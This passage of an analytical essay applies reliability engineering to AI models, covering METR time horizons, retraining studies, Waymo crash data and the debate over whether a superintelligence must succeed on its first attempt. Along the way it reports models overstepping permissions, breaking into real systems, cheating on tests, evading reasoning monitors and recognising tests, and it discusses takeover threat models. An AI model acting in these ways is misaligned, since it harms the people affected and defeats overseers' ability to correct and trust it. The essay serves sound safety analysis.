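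A cleaner test record can be a reason for concern with a learned system, whereas with a pump tested under the same conditions it is good news. Sol's cheating was fairly overt, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

### Looking inside the model

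Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a learned system to learn how they produce its behaviour. It is the main route to the fourth thing a margin needs, a model that links the design to the distance from failure. Unlike monitoring the reasoning that a language model writes down as it works, it does not depend on the language model writing down what it intends to do. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read this written reasoning.

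Developers are beginning to use interpretability during training. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, will analyse models' internals mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to Mowshowitz. That could be as useful as a vibration sensor on a pump, which can show that something is going wrong but doesn't predict the pressure at which the casing will burst.

Explanations of single answers are also incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how a model arrived at particular answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Methods may have improved since, but explaining answers a model has already given is not enough to establish a margin. Boeing predicted where the 777's wings would break and then broke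 them. Researchers would similarly need to predict from a model's internals how it will behave in a kind of situation nobody has tried, and then test the prediction.

Byrnes guesses that a usable specification for AGI would describe its motivation or disposition instead of its actions. He admits he does not know what that would look like, and thinks the field is nowhere near it. AI systems may also change before researchers understand them. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki expects that AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that abilities might then improve faster than monitoring and safety.

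## What the records of AI models show about their successors

Even if nobody can calculate a language model's margins, the waterworks can look at how earlier models performed. Like the old pump's log, their record supports a forecast only if the developers removed specific faults and the improvement carries over to the next model.

### Patching, retraining and replacing a model

Suppose the waterworks' agent orders the same bearing twice whenever a supplier's website is slow to confirm. The developer could patch the software around the model, for instance by blocking a second order for the same part within a day. Patching comes closest to changing the seal in a pump, because the model stays the same and its record of answering customers still counts.

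The developer could instead retrain the model on examples of correct ordering. Because the same numbers in a model affect many behaviours, the agent might stop ordering parts twice but also become less likely to reorder a part the town needs. Strictly, the developer then has to test everything again, as a foundry would if it could change a seal only by recasting the whole pump.

Replacing the model with a new generation changes even more. OpenAI writes that its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ranged from the mix of data in the first stage of training to the grading during reinforcement learning. While Delta inherited rocket parts whose faults Thor had already exposed, Astra's developers inherited mainly knowledge, including a list of old faults to test for. They checked that Astra resisted the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).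 Such a check can show that the old jailbreaks no longer work, but it gives little idea how many new ones would.

### Ten faults that retraining reduced

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of the best evidence that retraining can reduce a chosen fault. It had Claude look for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude found methods that improved the test scores for all ten without making the models less capable. For deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

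The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not used in its search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This suggests that a fix can still work on a larger model, though a larger model is not necessarily a new generation. The 85% is as good as the best programme average for fixes to US weapons, but it was measured on a benchmark rather than in actual use.

Every failure in the study also had a name and a test before the work began. Anthropic's tests, however, did not cover a failure in which several of its models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security exercises. Anthropic investigated and found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, which looks like reliability growth. But its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for it, including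 an exercise with no permitted solution.

### Successors that did worse

The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra may be a case of one fix making another fault worse. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing a task instead of stopping short, but also more likely to carry on without permission, sometimes with outside tools or services that could be unsafe. The two changes may be connected, since an agent that gives up easily has fewer chances to overstep, but OpenAI had yet to find the cause. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". The tests caught the problem before release.

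Whether GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for how often each model went beyond its authorised target. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own simulations, which used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

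| What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Completed an attack outside the assignment that nobody had asked for (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic workplace settings. Both sets of results could be right, because the testers used different situations and counted different things. AISI counted completed attacks, so its figures depend on skill as well as inclination. Suppose Sol started such attacks in 38% of runs and finished one in six, while Astra started them in 35% and finished five in six. These invented numbers would produce AISI's figures exactly, even though Astra would be slightly less inclined to attack.

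An AI model's good record may be due partly to its being less capable than its successor. Similarly, a software fault did no harm on Ariane 4 because that rocket built up horizontal speed more slowly than Ariane 5. An old fault can become dangerous in a more capable successor even if it occurs no more often.

### The same average, different agents

An average success rate doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose two agents both average 80% on a set of tasks. One has an 80% chance of completing each task, while the other always completes the same four fifths and never completes the rest.

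| | 80% chance on every task | Always or never |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds twice running on a random task | 64% | 80% |
| Succeeds at least once in two attempts | 96% | 80% |

Running the second agent again is like switching to a standby pump with the same design fault. But the town could learn which jobs that agent can do and give it only those.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes four qualities of an agent. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, robustness is how well the agent copes when conditions change, predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety concerns the harm its failures do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and that testers should examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result. Otherwise,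 an agent that deletes somebody's files but finishes the job would count as a success.

Real agents seem to lie between the two in the table, nearer to the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's tests, in which each model usually attempts a task several times. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. This length averaged about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual time horizon, which requires only one success.

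### Ord's half-life and Claude Opus 4.5

A town that wants its agent to succeed far more than half the time needs some way to get from METR's 50% time horizon to a stricter one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple one. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The 50% horizon, $T_{50}$, is then a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. The agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability

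$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

and the longest task it can complete with probability $p$ is

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

An AI agent's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. If a task were a chain of steps, with a constant chance of failure per unit of length and no recovery from a failed step, this horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25.

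Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit Ord's formula. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Given the 50% figure, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

Part of the gap may be noise. The lower end of METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon was 109 minutes, which would lower the prediction to 35 minutes. The fitting method also matters. METR found that its curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on tasks that should be easy. When it replaced every failure of the later Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record had more successes, because removing those failures allowed a steeper curve.

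In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted Weibull curves, the same family NIST used for car fuel pumps. The shape parameter was about 0.6 for most AI agents, and any value below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. With a shape of 0.6, the prediction for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer but still too high. A shape of 0.48 would give 27 minutes, but Hamilton's estimate of the shape for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who thought noise might be the reason.

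However, a falling curve does not prove that the risk falls within any one task. Suppose that 65% of tasks are easy, with a half-life of 770 minutes, and 35% are hard, with a half-life of 25 minutes. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its average success is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, the same as METR's figures for Opus 4.5. Nearly all the longer tasks it completes are easy, so the average failure rate appears to fall. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

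Zhao proves that METR's curves are not enough to determine whether the failure rate within a task is constant, and uses repeated runs instead. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long, even when some tasks are harder than others. Requiring four successes in four runs should therefore cut the time horizon to a quarter. The horizon actually falls by a factor of about 2.4, which suggests that the failure rate on a given task rises with length. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling rate.

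On METR's newer set, the result depends on whether the task lengths came from timing people or from estimates. It also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths, which would show directly whether the risk rises.

Until somebody does this, an 80% horizon is a weak basis for a promise to the town, and a 99% horizon is weaker still. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the 80% horizon of what appears to be Opus 4.5 on the newer set at about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and about 5 minutes for a random task. METR's own figure was 42 minutes, and one of its statisticians disputed Moss's treatment of estimated task lengths. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives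 a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though both fit the data about equally well.

### Forecasting one failure in a million requests

Some failures are so rare that ordinary tests will probably miss them. By the 3/p rule, 1,000 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, tries to estimate the rates of rarer failures by measuring how close each test came to a failure.

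A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a request has some probability of producing a given bad output, even if that output never appears in testing. The researchers call this the elicitation probability. For an output with an exact wording, testers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to successive tokens. The aim is to forecast the highest elicitation probability among all the requests the model will receive in use.

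The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood. Let $Q(n)$ be the highest elicitation probability to expect among $n$ requests. The researchers assume that

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-a}$$

The constants $c$ and $a$ are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test, and the curve is then extended to the number of requests expected in use.

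Suppose the worst of 1,000 test requests has a 1 in 163,000 chance of producing the bad output, so $-\ln Q$ is 12. If $a$ is 0.1, increasing the number of requests a thousandfold halves this to 6, so the worst of a million requests has a chance of about 1 in 400. The forecast is 1 in 4,900 if $a$ is 0.05, and 1 in 71 if it is 0.15. With only ten points to fit, an error of that size in $a$ would be ordinary. The paper acknowledges that its forecasts are sensitive to chance differences between test sets.

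The method also assumes that the requests a model receives in use resemble the test requests. If testers sample requests from ordinary customers and an attacker then searches for the worst possible request, the curve no longer applies. Still, developers can apply the method to the new model before release, which is an advantage over relying on a predecessor's record.

### Waymo's crash record

Self-driving cars are the best case for reliability growth in a learned system because a crash is easy to recognise, the job stays much the same, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March 2026. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers in the same areas. EVwire gives the number of crashes avoided, from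 which approximate totals can be calculated.

| Crashes in 220 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

The estimated reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 82% to 99% if the human figure is exact. Even 82% would be a large improvement on human drivers. These are Waymo's own calculations, but outsiders have checked part of the record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from an American road safety institute that insurers fund, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. A peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

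All this shows that the cars crash much less often than people do, but it is harder to show that they are still improving. Waymo's previous update, at about 170 million miles, reported 92% fewer serious crashes, 83% fewer with airbags deployed and 82% fewer with injuries. The last two figures have hardly changed since. The rise in the serious-crash figure from 92% to 94% seems to mean that the cars had no serious crash in the next 50 million miles, but even at the earlier crash rate, the chance of that was about 40%. Waymo has also been adding new cities, so a steady average could hide improvement in the old ones.

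These totals combine miles driven at different times, so they cannot isolate the effect of a software update. At the injury rate in the table, Waymo would need about 70 million miles before an update and 70 million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. At 4 million miles a week, each period would last about four months. To detect a 20% reduction, each period would have to last nearly two and a half years, and Waymo is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for that long.

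### Why token prices are not a learning curve

Language models have no comparable record of use, but their developers publish prices per token. If the price for a given level of ability falls year after year, the price record can look like Wright's learning curve.

But token prices do not follow one repeated design. A token is a model's output, as water is a pump's, and its price can fall because the developer switches to a smaller model, buys faster chips, runs them more efficiently or accepts a lower profit. The developer can do any of these without finding and removing a fault in the model's behaviour.

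A job can cost more even when tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls by 80% but a new agent uses eight times as many tokens, the job costs 60% more. Ord has written an essay on whether the costs of AI agents are rising exponentially.

A falling price may even be a reason for new tests, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, and this may change its behaviour in ways that its usual tests miss. The town should ask about such a saving, as it would about a thinner casing.

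## The dispute over an attempt that cannot be repeated

If the town's agent does badly, the waterworks can switch it off and go back to the old software. Reliability growth depends on being able to correct a failure and try again. Delta's makers could learn from Thor's failures because they were still able to build another rocket. Some AI researchers think a very capable AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to correct it.

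Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued this for years and set it out at length in 2026. In outline:

1. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone if something went badly enough wrong. Nobody would be left to try again.
2. Any test that people can afford to fail has to use an AI, or conditions, in which this cannot happen.
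3. The safe AIs and conditions differ from the dangerous ones in ways that matter. An AI too weak to overpower people has a reason to behave well that a stronger one lacks.
4. The first AI that could do irreversible harm is therefore a new design in untested conditions, and it has to work.

Yudkowsky compares the third step to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The argument does not require a sudden jump in ability, because a gradual increase can also leave too little time to respond. In 1940 German troops crossed into France one battalion after another, but France had no time to extend its fortifications before the next one came.

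These steps don't show how likely failure is. Yudkowsky thinks it is very likely. He argues that people understand the workings of AI far less well than NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft, and that NASA still lost some, such as those on two Mars missions.

### Viking 1

Viking 1 landed in July 1976 on a mission planned to last 90 days, and it was still sending back pictures and weather data six years later. Engineers could correct its software by radio, but Yudkowsky argues that a mistake could also destroy their ability to make corrections.

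The official record is by Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*. By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. On 19 November, engineers sent it a new charging routine, and its next transmission never came. The routine had overwritten the data that told the main antenna where to find Earth. (Yudkowsky dates the update to 11 November and has the antenna pointing at an orbiter, but both Viking orbiters were already off.)

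The lander's backups depended on the same antenna. One of its two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna. Engineers had programmed the lander to transmit automatically if it received nothing for about two months, in case the last receiver failed too, but this transmission also relied on the lost pointing data. They calculated that a powerful enough command would get through at ten or more times the necessary strength, even with the antenna off target. They tried for months but heard nothing. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a statement from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, said that contact was probably impossible.

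Viking 1 illustrates an irreversible mistake, but it is a poor example of a new design failing in untested conditions because the lander had been taking commands on Mars for six years. Engineers also had a program that simulated the lander, which they used afterwards to work out where the antenna was pointing, so they could perhaps have caught the mistake before sending the update.

The same spacecraft also shows that a single attempt can succeed. It was the first American craft to try to land on Mars, and no test on Earth could reproduce the whole descent. Yudkowsky explains such successes by saying that competent engineers take on only projects they understand well enough. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because science has no adequate theory of how such a virus would work. He thinks superintelligence is at least as far beyond present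 understanding.

### Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it on 21 August 1993, as it prepared to enter orbit. The spacecraft had orders to turn off its transmitter for a few minutes while small explosive charges opened valves to pressurise its fuel tanks, because the shock might damage the radio. It never came back on the air. (Yudkowsky places the accident at the restart of the engine, which was not due for another 68 hours.)

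The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no data from those minutes, so it worked through about 60 possible causes by elimination. It thought the most probable cause was that a gram or two of oxidiser had seeped through valves during the eleven-month flight and condensed in cold pipes. When the tanks came under pressure, the oxidiser would have met the fuel, and the reaction could have burst a pipe and set the spacecraft spinning. The Board could not rule out three other causes, and most of its tests of the mixture produced no surge in pressure.

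Yudkowsky emphasises that NASA knew all the relevant physics and still could not predict the outcome, but the history of the valves suggests a more ordinary failure. According to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 managers postponed this until the spacecraft neared Mars, because other spacecraft had had trouble after early pressurisation. Valves meant to work for five days near Earth then had to work for eleven months in the cold, and the postponement probably led to the spacecraft's loss.

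After the loss, JPL tested identical valves on the ground and found what the Board called a "rather surprising" amount of leakage. The laboratory could learn this without sending anything to Mars, but somebody had to think of testing the valves for the longer wait.

The Board also criticised the programme for relying too much on inherited hardware, software and procedures for a fundamentally different mission. Mars Observer was supposed to be a slightly modified military weather satellite, but engineers changed some of its systems so much that their earlier record no longer applied, and failed to requalify others for three years in interplanetary space. The Board found "no direct linkage" between this weakness and the loss.

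That last finding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Board's report, which cites the propulsion system's design as an example of misplaced reliance on heritage. The most probable cause of the loss was in that system. JPL's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) likewise lists the pressurisation system among the inherited designs that were not robust enough for a long mission. It recommends that engineers review every difference between a design's old and new uses, and repeat the review whenever the mission changes.

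The Board's summary omitted the decision to delay pressurisation, although that decision offers one of the most useful lessons of the accident. The Board's chairman called the omission an oversight. The Los Angeles Times (1994) found the decision in four volumes of documentation that NASA had not released to the press.

### What weaker AIs can teach

Yudkowsky's best-known critics were answering an earlier version of his argument, which appeared in a list he published in June 2022. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accused him of switching between the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano expects such experiments to provide a lot of feedback, as they do in ordinary research and development.

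Sam Marks of Anthropic said that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the deception and change their methods. The behaviour of recent models gives this reply some support. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly in METR's tests, and Anthropic wrote new tests after its models broke into real organisations' systems.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can learn from failures they survive, even if they must succeed at the one attempt where failure could be fatal. Developers might catch an AI trying to seize power, study how it came to do so and train the next one differently.

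One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 argument combined these replies into a dilemma. If a kind of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it in weak AIs. If it appears late, they will already have fairly capable AIs without that problem, which can do much of the safety research. This is probably the most hopeful version of the case for experiments. It holds only if lessons from the early form still apply to the later one, or if the AIs become useful for safety research well before they become dangerous. People must also be able to check the AIs' research.

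Yudkowsky answers that he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems. In his 2022 list, he wrote that people can gather "all sorts of information" from AIs too weak to kill anyone. He writes that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without earlier probes, from which NASA had learned a great deal, but not enough to prevent the failure.

The remaining disagreement is about how much carries over from weak AIs to strong ones. Several readers pointed out that the 2026 argument does not settle this, and Yudkowsky's critics have not settled it either. Anthropic's retraining study did measure transfer, and its fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Yudkowsky is worried about the step from an AI that cannot overpower people to one that can, and no experiment has tested that step.

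### Faults that nobody sees

Engineers can learn from a failure only if they notice it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives several examples in which trial and error fails because engineers do not notice the problem.

In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They fix some faults but stop the program from reporting others. The dashboard shows fewer errors each month, but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect, removing the faults that raters notice and favouring those they tend to miss.

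Another problem is not knowing what to ask. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, people build it everywhere, and then somebody finds out that it is easy to turn into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not have revealed this.

A second AI might give a warning, but people would have to know whether to believe it. Suppose a medieval lord sees gunpowder for the first time as an enemy makes it. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that making it is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them. The same problem complicates the plan to have AIs do the safety research, although checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

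Wentworth's only historical case is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use, so no short laboratory test of the fuel would have shown it. Governments eventually banned it, which shows that a fault can stay hidden for a long time and still be corrected.

Wentworth also argues that if trial and error works for AI, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers should focus on the cases where it fails. This is a reasonable way to choose research projects, but it is not evidence of how common those cases are.

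### The Wright brothers

The Wright brothers' work shows how much people can learn from safe experiments. They began with a kite in 1899 and moved on to gliders. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel, tested small model wings in it and corrected their figures. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which made hundreds of flights. By the time they added an engine, they had largely solved lift and control.

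The Wright brothers' experiments applied to powered flight because air flows over a model wing much as it does over a full-sized one, and the brothers knew how to scale up the measurements. The poor lift of their 1901 glider was also obvious immediately, and the brothers survived it.

Even so, their first attempt at powered flight failed on 14 December 1903, when Wilbur climbed too steeply, stalled and damaged the machine. The brothers repaired it and flew successfully three days later. Christiano's side can argue that their work with kites, gliders and a wind tunnel got them within three days of success. Yudkowsky could reply that they still needed a second attempt.

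### More than one dangerous attempt

A successful first attempt would not end the danger if people went on to build more powerful AIs. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that the risk would then have to fall quickly. Let $p_n$ be the chance that the $n$th such AI causes an irreversible loss. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving the first $N$ is

$$S_N = \prod_{n=1}^{N}(1-p_n)$$

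As $N$ grows without limit, this stays above zero only if the sum of the $p_n$ is finite. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% risk.

| Risk on the *n*th attempt | Survive 10 | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 10% divided by *n* | 74% | 59% | 47% |
| Halves each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the thousandth attempt is a thousandth as likely to fail as the first, but the chance of surviving every attempt still falls towards zero. Ordinary reliability growth is slower. On Duane's curve the failure rate falls, but the expected total number of failures keeps rising for as long as the system runs. A pump manufacturer can accept this because it can repair the pump after each failure.

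The calculation assumes that the risk from each new AI is independent. If one safe, very capable AI could help people make the next one safe, or stop them from building dangerous ones, later risks might fall much faster, a possibility that makes the first attempt matter even more.

### What divides the two sides

Much of the dispute is about the size of the shift from test to use. If the first dangerous AI closely resembles the ones before it, Christiano's ordinary research and development should work fairly well. Engineering records offer evidence about moderate shifts. About three in ten new rocket designs have failed on their first flight, far below the near-certain failure that Yudkowsky expects for AI. But rocket engineers meet most of Byrnes's conditions, such as knowing the environment and having models that predict performance, and AI developers do not. No one can say how large the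 shift to a superintelligence would be in comparison, either. The National Academies had the same trouble measuring how close a new warhead was to tested ones.

People also disagree about whether the harm would be irreversible. An AI that cheats at its work or misunderstands an instruction is misaligned too, but people could usually correct it. Other AIs might stop an AI that tried to seize power, and some readers noted that such an AI might also get only one attempt. Yudkowsky replies that relying on AIs to restrain one another is itself a plan that has to work the first time. Engineering records are little help, because people survived every recorded failure and could investigate it. Viking 1 shows, though, that a system people can update may become impossible to correct after one bad update.

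The last disagreement is about whether failures will show up early. Engineering records provide more evidence on this, but it is mixed. Sibly and Walker found warning signs before each of the bridge collapses they studied, and Challenger's seals had eroded on earlier flights, but people misread the signs. Mars Observer seemed to be working normally until its transmitter was turned off. Some language models can also recognise a test, which none of these machines could do.

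Developers could measure part of this now by writing down, before they train each new model, which faults they expect it to have and which fixes they expect to carry over from the last one, then counting how often they were wrong. JASON's reviewers proposed a similar count of surprises for nuclear tests. Few wrong predictions would support Christiano's side, at least for the next model of similar size. Many wrong predictions about models too weak to do irreversible harm would be a strong reason not to build a model capable of such harm.
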